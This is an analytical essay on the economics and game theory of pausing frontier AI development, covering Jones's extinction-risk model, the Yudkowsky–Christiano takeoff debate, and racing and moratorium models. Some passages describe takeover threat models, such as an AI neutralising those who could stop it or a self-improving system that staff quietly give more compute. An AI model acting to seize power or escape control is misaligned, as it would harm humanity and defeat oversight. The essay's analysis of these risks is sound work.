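Critics reply that members of a cartel would want the same thing, because competitors can all earn more by agreeing to hold back supply or improvements. A pause agreed among the leading AI companies might be similar enough to raise problems under antitrust law. EconoTimes adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller companies from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence.

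The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the leading AI companies are capturing their regulators. As UA.News summarises his view, companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public sight, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are largely wary of the industry. Public debate makes a bad rule harder to hide, but a company can still support a rule because it would hurt competitors.

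A better test is whether the leading companies would support a slowdown that helps their competitors catch up. Plan A would help them by making developers publish how they train their models, and the reviewer expects the leading companies to dislike losing market share that way. If a company supports only slowdowns that preserve its lead, the cartel explanation becomes more convincing. A self-interested pause could still reduce the danger, because it would give safety researchers the same amount of time whatever the companies' motives. But the companies would have no reason to continue it once a new model looked profitable.

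### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

A slow takeoff might also change how much people care about safety. Someone who already has a comfortable life gains less from more income and has more to lose by dying. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Charles Jones, uses this idea to model when a society should use AI that brings both fast growth and a risk of human extinction. An economics journal published the final version in 2024, but the figures below come from the working paper.

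In the simpler version of the model, a society uses AI for T years. Consumption per person (spending on goods and services) grows at rate g from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year of use brings a risk δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Consuming c gives a person utility, or wellbeing, of u(c). Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and looks for the T that maximizes expected wellbeing, e^(−δT) × u(c).

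The society should continue for as long as

g > δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The left side is a year's gain in consumption, and the right side is the extinction risk multiplied by v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v from economists' value of roughly $10 million for an American life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. With v at 6, a year of 10% growth is worth an extinction risk of up to about 1.7%.

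Whether people become more cautious as they grow richer depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the logarithmic case, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. If γ is greater than 1, wellbeing can never rise above ū, even with infinite consumption.

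Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure he describes as made up. The society then stops when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Waiting this long is optimal in the model, even though the total risk of extinction by then is one in three. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so the society stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never start under any of these assumptions.

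The same formulas show how a slow takeoff could change people's choices. If consumption doubles, as output would in four years at 19% growth, the largest yearly risk worth taking for 10% growth falls from 1.7% to 0.8% with γ at 2, and to 0.4% with γ at 3. With logarithmic utility, it falls only to 1.5%. Poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth, so rich and poor countries could reasonably disagree about when to stop.

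### How longer lives change the answer

In a fuller version of the model, the society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also fall by half, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking.

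| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives would justify far more. Rich people gain little from buying more, but they would value an extra century of life highly, and Jones points out that this gain is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction.

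Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because more future wellbeing is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Many readers will distrust the model because of that result. Jones notes that it treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would disagree.

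These results support the medical case for building AI eventually, but they don't show that developers should refuse to pause. The fuller model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a pause only delays the benefits. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends his model to pauses, was corrected in August 2025. According to the correction, the original code contained an error, and some pause is worthwhile in certain cases under the new code.

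Jones's value of life gives a rough test of whether a one-year pause is worthwhile. With v at 6, permanently losing 6% of consumption is about as bad as a 1% risk of extinction. The pause with the largest loss in the earlier table lowers output by 7.6% in every later year, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 1.3 percentage points. If existing models keep growth at 15.2%, the lasting loss is 3.2%, and a reduction of about half a point is enough. If the pause also delayed cures that would halve the death rate, the required reduction would rise by another half a point in either case, even if the cures would otherwise have arrived at once. Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Such a reduction would easily exceed these thresholds, unless the risk is already very small.

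Jones has since written a separate paper on how much a society should spend on reducing the risk, but the values in his first paper allow a rough estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or 12.5% of consumption. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would still be worth $500 a year per person. A society willing to pay this much for safety research should also be willing to pay it for a pause that reduced the risk equally.

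Jones's models describe what a society should choose, not what companies will do. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another reworking of his paper, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI and calls this "a big if!" A company's own calculation can be very different. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 billion and add 0.01% to the chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $8 trillion for the world's eight billion people but only $1 million for the company's thousand most senior people. A company that counted only its own gains and losses would therefore train a model that a society following Jones's rule would forbid.

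## The view that danger would arrive before rapid growth

The two previous views both assume that rapid growth would come before the greatest danger, but disagree over whether that growth would tempt people to carry on or give them time to stop. Yudkowsky rejects this assumption. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate about takeoff speeds, he expected the world economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, pausing would not mean giving up growth of 19% a year, but people would not get several years of such growth as a warning either.

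### Why output might stay on trend

Yudkowsky's main reason is that more cleverness would do little to speed up most of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would save less than a day. He thinks houses and aircraft are similar, because rules account for much of their cost. In one of his examples, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but everyone dies a few years before regulators would have approved it.

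A laboratory doesn't need that kind of permission to train a model, so AI could advance quickly while the economy barely changed. Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale.

Christiano replied that a boom would start elsewhere, in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky answered that governments often make the same mistake everywhere at once. He pointed out that no developed country has opened its borders, although he thinks open borders would greatly increase world output.

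Christiano is probably right that at least one large country would welcome AI, but that might not be enough. Suppose a country that produces a fifth of world output does so, while the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year. That country would have to grow by about 53% a year for world output to double in four years. Regulation could therefore prevent a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, without stopping AI everywhere.

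Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would settle their disagreement before it was too late. Christiano suggested world economic growth of 10% in a single year "before doom". He thought this was very likely, though it might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought 10% would be hard to reach and wanted to exclude any rebound from a pandemic. But he said his view did not rule it out, and that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. They did not settle the terms, partly because the bet could resolve in Yudkowsky's favor only when the world ended.

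### The critical-mass comparison

Christiano argued that there would be early warning because a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one and have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effect would be nearly as large. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of k new ones (the multiplication factor), N neutrons become N × kⁿ after n generations.

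After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. This 0.2% difference in k determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

In AI research, the equivalent of k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement allows AI to make by itself. If that number is just below one, progress soon stops unless people help, but if it is just above one, progress continues and accelerates without them. Engineers could approach this threshold in small steps, and the last system below it might still earn very little. Yudkowsky illustrated this by asking where the earlier cryptocurrency was that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

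In the same exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano objected that the first self-improving AI would be slow. If one system could transform itself in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is already thousands of times faster.

Christiano roughly estimated that once AI has made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling of its speed might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. So even his gradual account might leave only a year between the first doubling of research speed and an explosion. Developers would therefore have most of their time to pause before that first doubling, while AI was already changing the economy.

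Christiano also thinks large jumps are rare in fields where people have already spent heavily. He argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made rapid progress partly because a large laboratory had taken up a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expects that by the time AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, companies will have invested trillions of dollars in it and found the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic pile were small projects within the much larger fields of transport and military research, and that companies investing trillions in AI might likewise overlook the approach that turns out to matter.

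The chain reaction shows that gradual technical progress can have a sudden effect. It isn't evidence about whether AI research has such a threshold, or how quickly AI would improve after crossing it. A multiplication factor of 1.001 causes fast growth only if the generations are short. The physicists who built the first pile could measure the multiplication of neutrons as they added material, and they knew roughly when the pile would become critical, but AI developers have no equally reliable measure of how close they are to any such threshold.

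### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo raised a related objection in 2020, without assuming that AI would improve abruptly. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This point could come well before any catastrophe, for instance when a company deploys a system that nobody can later remove.

More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities and follow after different delays. An AI that could outwit its opponents might be no good at building houses. Businesses around the world would also need years to adopt AI before it noticeably affected world output, whereas an AI seizing power would only have to neutralise those who could stop it. Kokotajlo claimed that anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why,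 not that the point of no return must come first.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the world's oceans. World output was still close to its old trend, and its growth did not pick up much until about 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the point of no return came at least 150 years before that acceleration. They had plenty of other warnings, though, since the conquest took two centuries and the ships were visible from the coast. Kokotajlo admits the comparison is far from perfect.

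He also described two possible futures in which growth would mislead people who relied on it. In one, a government and a leading technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to defeat its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, and output doubles over four years only after people have lost control. Christiano's definition would still count this as a slow takeoff. In the other, people see years of profitable AI and frightening incidents, but robots and self-driving cars take so long to spread that growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though people had ample reason to pause.

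Kokotajlo therefore prefers to judge a takeoff by what people would experience before the point of no return. He asks whether there would be warning shots, whether decision-makers would understand the risk, how much AI systems would differ from one another, how many groups would hold power, and how strange the world would already be. All of these are more directly relevant to a pause than economic output is.

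Christiano was not persuaded and, according to Kokotajlo, replied that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so a system could speed up growth in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. The rise in Anthropic's sales during 2026 is consistent with this for models that customers can simply start using. But the software industry accounts for only about 2% of the US economy, and robots and medicines take much longer to reach users.

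### Revenue as an earlier test

AI revenue might be an earlier signal than world output. In 2021 Christiano expected AI companies to earn trillions of dollars a year before AI could end the world. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%. Yudkowsky thought trillions in revenue unlikely, again because of regulation, though he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

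Christiano later argued that revenue had already counted against the fast view. On the slow view, he wrote, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year first, and he treated each of the six tenfold steps in that range as equally likely. He expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, which would be past the first two steps. The fast view gave a two-thirds chance of revenue getting that high before explosive growth, so reaching it would shift the odds towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

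Revenue has now passed that mark. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and the lower estimate of about $50 billion for OpenAI total about $131 billion, which gives a factor of about 3.2. Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at around 30%. Applying the factor to those odds would lower the chance to about 12%.

A critic of this argument objected that the fast view implies nothing about how much revenue weaker AI will earn, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He added that anyone could have foreseen at least $1 billion in sales, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and computers had been doing some of its cheaper work since the 1990s. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect weaker AI not to transform the world first, and that expectation would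 be wrong if revenue grew large enough.

Both have a point, and the result depends on the lowest revenue that people should have expected all along.

| Lowest revenue the fast view allowed | Shift in the odds at $131 billion | A 30% chance of a fast takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (Christiano's assumption) | 3.2 | 12% |
| $1 billion | 2.1 | 17% |
| $100 billion | 1.06 | 29% |

The evidence favours Christiano, but how strongly is a matter of judgement. Revenue would have to grow another 76-fold to reach even $10 trillion. Yudkowsky's point about prototypes would still apply at that scale, because a rich industry could produce a dangerous system that it had never sold.

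### Growth in 2026 and the bottleneck argument

Economic growth so far is consistent with both views. The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, and AI has added to that mostly through investment, with no widespread gain in productivity. Over the same period, AI has gone from a coding assistant that Christiano called "still not useful" in 2021 to agents that can break into another company's computers. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would advance like this without rapid growth, but Christiano also expected AI to have little effect on total output until fairly close to an explosion.

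Most economists expect growth over the next few years to be closer to Yudkowsky's trend than to Christiano's boom, although few share Yudkowsky's fears. Jones, whose model of growth and extinction appeared in the previous section, argued in 2026 that the tasks hardest to automate would hold back the economy. His argument is summarised on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published his article. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even with the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

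Jones compares the economy to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold. However good the shuttle's other parts were, they could not make up for the failed seals. Similarly, AI cannot create land or natural resources, and organisations may take decades to change how they work. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. If that happened within four years, in an economy already growing at 3.1% a year, output would rise by about a third over the period.

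A standard formula for this kind of economy reproduces the 19% figure. Suppose AI does a share s of all tasks at no cost and without limit. Let σ measure how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, so that σ = 0 means it can't at all. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if the displaced workers do nothing else, or

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) if they all move to the tasks that AI cannot do.

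| σ | Half of tasks automated: workers idle | Half: workers move | Three-quarters automated: workers idle | Three-quarters: workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Jones's increase of 19% matches the case in which half of all tasks are automated, σ is 0.2 and displaced workers stay idle. If those workers all found work in the remaining tasks, output would more than double. But retraining that many people would take a long time, so this kind of automation alone still looks unlikely to double output within four years.

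The two debaters in Asterisk disagreed along similar lines in 2023. Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist, thought AI that could automate most work would probably cause explosive growth, meaning at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. He argued that because any number of people can use the same idea, doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, since the larger workforce also produces more ideas. For much of history, extra output supported a larger population, which then discovered more ideas. This feedback weakened in the twentieth century because human populations can grow only so fast. Companies could multiply AI workers much faster by buying more chips.

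Besiroglu thought output might rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. In the table, a σ of 0.5 gives a sixteenfold increase if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, and a σ of 0.7 would give roughly a hundredfold increase. He also expected investors to concentrate on automating whatever still limited growth. He gave a 65% chance of explosive growth if such AI arrives and about an 80% chance that it arrives this century, which together imply about a 52% chance of explosive growth this century.

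Matt Clancy, an economist, put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% if such AI arrives. He described a model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, freeing researchers to help with the rest, while every remaining task becomes 1% harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to speed up, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or automate all of them. Besiroglu replied that AI differs from earlier machines in this respect because one system could learn many tasks at once.

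Both sides of this debate give some support to the view that growth would come too late to act on. If Jones is right, AI could do all cognitive work while the economy still looked fairly normal. If Besiroglu is right, the boom comes when AI can do most human work, which may be too late for anyone who wants a halt before general AI.

Bottlenecks might delay the danger too. If even one essential part of AI research still needed people, AI could not improve itself faster than people could do that part. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also assumes that bottlenecks are severe in the economy but mild in AI research. This is plausible, since AI research consists mostly of writing code and running experiments on computers the company already controls.

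### A pause without a boom

If danger comes before rapid growth, a pause would cost the world much less. If it cut world growth from 3.1% to 2.1% for a year, the first-year loss would be $1.2 trillion, compared with $10.8 trillion in the slow-takeoff example. The combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI are only about 0.1% of world output, so a one-point cut leaves room for a severe fall in investment. If the world never recovered the lost growth, output would stay about 1% lower. At the value of life Jones used in his earlier paper, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.16 percentage points.

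Fewer people would have a reason to oppose a pause if the danger came before rapid growth. No large group of displaced workers would be living on income from AI profits, and most public budgets would not yet depend on AI. A government might therefore find it easier to order a pause before a boom than during one. Companies would find it hardly any easier to pause voluntarily, because developers and their investors would still have a great deal to lose.

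Knowing when to act would be harder. Growth statistics would be a poor trigger even if AI did affect them, because they are published late and then revised. The US government published its first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 about a month after the quarter ended, then raised it by 0.9 percentage points a month later. If research speed were doubling every three months, a great deal could happen before officials settled on a figure.

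Yudkowsky has sketched another way the decisive moment might look, as one possibility among many. A laboratory uses an AI to build a better AI, and the staff are so excited by the result that they give it ten times as much computing power. They debate whether to tell an influential outsider and decide against it. In such a case, the last chance to pause would come in a private meeting about an internal result, before the company had a new product on sale or economists had noticed anything unusual.

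That makes internal use of AI the most important stage to restrict, but ending a restriction suddenly could be dangerous. In 2021, Christiano said he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. Suppose AI became good enough during a ban to make research eight times faster. On Christiano's rough numbers, developers who went through each doubling of research speed would have a year between the first doubling and an explosion. If governments lifted the ban all at once, developers would start at eight times the old speed, with only three months left. Anthropic's planned wait of 14 days is too short to build up much unused AI capability, but a ban lasting several years could build up a lot. Governments would be safer lifting such a ban in stages.

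## Whether one developer would stop if its rivals might not

The executives in a meeting like that would also have to guess what their rivals would do, because a company that stopped alone might lose its lead without making the world much safer.

### Two companies and a shared danger

Suppose two equal companies would each be worth $100 billion if both paused. If only one races, it takes $20 billion of value from the other, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies. If both race, neither gains on the other, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The table shows one company's expected value in billions of dollars.

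| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 100 | 64 |
| Company races | 96 | 70 |

The 96 is 80% of $120 billion, and the 64 is 80% of $80 billion. Each company does better by making the same choice as its rival, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Both companies prefer the mutual pause, but each will keep to it only while it trusts the other to do the same.

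A larger prize destroys this pause, and a larger shared risk can restore it.

| Prize for racing alone | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 20% | 30% | 96 | 64 | 70 | Both pause, or both race |
| $50 billion | 20% | 30% | 120 | 40 | 70 | Both race |
| $50 billion | 40% | 60% | 90 | 30 | 40 | Both pause, or both race |
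| $50 billion | 40% | 80% | 90 | 30 | 20 | Both pause |

With a prize of $50 billion and the original risks, each company races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of training costs. If the risk doubles, racing against a paused rival is worth only $90 billion, so a mutual pause is stable again. If the risk when both companies race is 80%, a company should pause even if its rival races.

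If W is the prize in billions of dollars and p is the risk when one company races alone, a mutual pause is stable when (1 − p) × (100 + W) is no more than 100. That requires p to be at least W / (100 + W), which is 17% for a prize of $20 billion, 33% for $50 billion and 50% for $100 billion. With a prize of $100 billion, a company that paused alone would lose everything, so if its rival raced, it would race too at any risk short of certainty.

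Rapid growth alone does not make the pause harder to sustain in this example. If a boom doubled both the value of each company and the prize, the required risk would stay the same, because it depends on the share of its rival's business that a leader can take. But the table, like the example of training costs, leaves out any new customers that racing would bring to both companies.

### From a choice of safety to a choice of moratorium

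Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started the formal work on this problem with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 journal article. As later authors describe its model, several developers race to build powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The value of finishing first gives them a reason to skimp on safety. Disaster becomes more likely as the winner's advantage grows and when developers know more about one another's progress. The second result is surprising because people usually recommend openness as a way to prevent races.

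Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman capped the harm from a disaster at the benefit of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit and model two states deciding whether to impose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a disaster. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about the technology, and the higher it is, the less a state's effort affects its chance of winning.

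For two equally capable states, with B = 0.15/σ, their formulas reduce to two conditions. A mutual pause is stable if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / 0.3 − 1,

and a state should pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
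| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values of C, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In the first row, governments could sustain a pause if they thought losing control of AI was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put C far above 1.6, though a government that sees the main danger as a large industrial accident might not.

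A lead makes agreement harder. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader should pause, whatever its rival does, once C reaches about 1.4, but the trailing state won't join until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and their formulas support that. But in their model somebody still wins when both states pause, so the "moratorium" is closer to careful, slower development than to a ban. The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

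### When companies can change speed

In both of those models, each player decides only once. A real developer can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a full race. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could come at any time.

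If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and lasting restraint are stable, as in the first payoff table. If the danger is high, only restraint is stable. Faster safety research helps because firms can then move quickly without getting ahead of it. But even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms, they may race at some levels of danger.

In the model, faster growth also raises the level of danger at which self-interested firms would hold back, because restraint costs them more profit. Suppose profits grow at a yearly rate k when both firms race, safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, and the yearly risk is constant once the firms get ahead of safety research. The two firms then do better by keeping level with safety research than by racing forever if the yearly risk exceeds (1 − g) × k. If safety research moves at half speed,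 the risk must exceed 5% a year when racing makes profits grow by 10% a year, and 10% a year when racing makes them grow by 20%.

In the restrained equilibrium, two equally advanced firms pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research but race if they are far ahead. Existing AI systems remain dangerous during a pause in this model, so a long wait for safety research means years of risk with no growth to offset it. Companies that miss the early chance to stop may therefore have less reason to stop later, which argues against waiting for an economic boom before making the case for a pause.

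In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities private until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Outsiders already find it hard to tell whether a developer has started a training run, so real companies are much closer to this version of the model than to the one where rivals can see new capabilities right away.

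### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might fail to do so.

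In the model, the two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. The danger comes only from developing AI, so it ends when both firms have stopped, while profits from existing AI systems continue. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if the extra month added 5% to profits at a 2% risk, but stop if the month added 3% at a 4% risk.

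If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where these two percentages are equal, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The firms may still take more risk than a monopolist would, since a monopolist has no rival to beat and could stop earlier.

A delay in detecting that a rival has stopped can undo this result. If the delay is very long, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. If it is shorter, they do stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so both go past the point where they would have stopped without the delay. The average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

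Each firm may also suspect that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might stop immediately or never. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can at first make stopping less likely, because a firm that can quickly check whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see instead of stopping first. Only very fast detection removes that temptation. If companies promised to publish their training plans every three months, for example, each might wait for the others' reports before stopping.

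### What makes racing companies go so fast

A developer might race because it wants its profits sooner, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company wipes out all three.

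Gan measures how much each extra month of delay would lower the total risk in percentage points of cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk in each month. A rule that bound all three companies and served their joint interest would keep adding months of delay as long as each one removed at least 0.25 points, which makes up for getting their profits a month later. A single company would require at least 8.25 points. Of these, 0.25 again makes up for the later profits, 0.5 arises because the company counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and 7.5 is the value of a better chance at the prize.

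| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize remains, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each company counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
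| One rule for all, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing only the prize for speed closes about 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each company must already count all the hazard it adds, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. Because the result depends on which motive is removed first, 91% is not the contest's share of the danger. The average of the two figures is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

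Gan's calculation is also somewhat circular. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then makes the prize just attractive enough to explain this, without having observed how strongly companies want to win. The calculation does show that, on these assumptions, impatience and uncounted harm would be far too weak to produce such a race, so something else has to supply most of the pressure.

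The chance of catastrophe would rise from 53% with two racing companies to 81% with four or five. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, but the industry gains much less safety than if every company followed the same rule. A voluntary promise to adopt the common pace would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave that incentive unchanged.

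One solution would be for every company to publish its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

### How long a leader can wait

A developer with a lead can stop for a while before anyone overtakes it. A six-month lead could allow a pause longer than six months, because followers learn from leaders. When the leader stops, followers have less and less new work to learn from, so they slow down as they catch up.

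Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a formula for this. Let u be the follower's progress from learning from the leader divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at a steady speed, the leader stays ahead for its original lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
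|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 15 months |

Nobody has measured these shares for real companies. Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart would put them near the three-month column. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks fits within that lead at every share, but a one-year pause does not fit at any.

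The formula also assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up. In a takeoff it would, as companies added chips and used better AI to do the research. In Gan's fuller calculation, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months. Two large American companies are closer to this case than to one where the follower is much weaker, though they probably do learn from each other.

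A developer that pauses and loses its lead may still finish first. In one of the simulations, a leader waits for 36 months while a follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's at the same level of capability. A company could count on recovering only if it were much stronger than its rivals.

### An 18-month takeoff and a 36-month takeoff

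*Agreements Have a Clock* also compares a faster takeoff with a slower one. The players are two countries, one six months behind the other. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, so a pause near the start would come before general AI. "Faster" and "slower" refer to technical progress, and neither version has to meet Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff.

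| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| If both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| If both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
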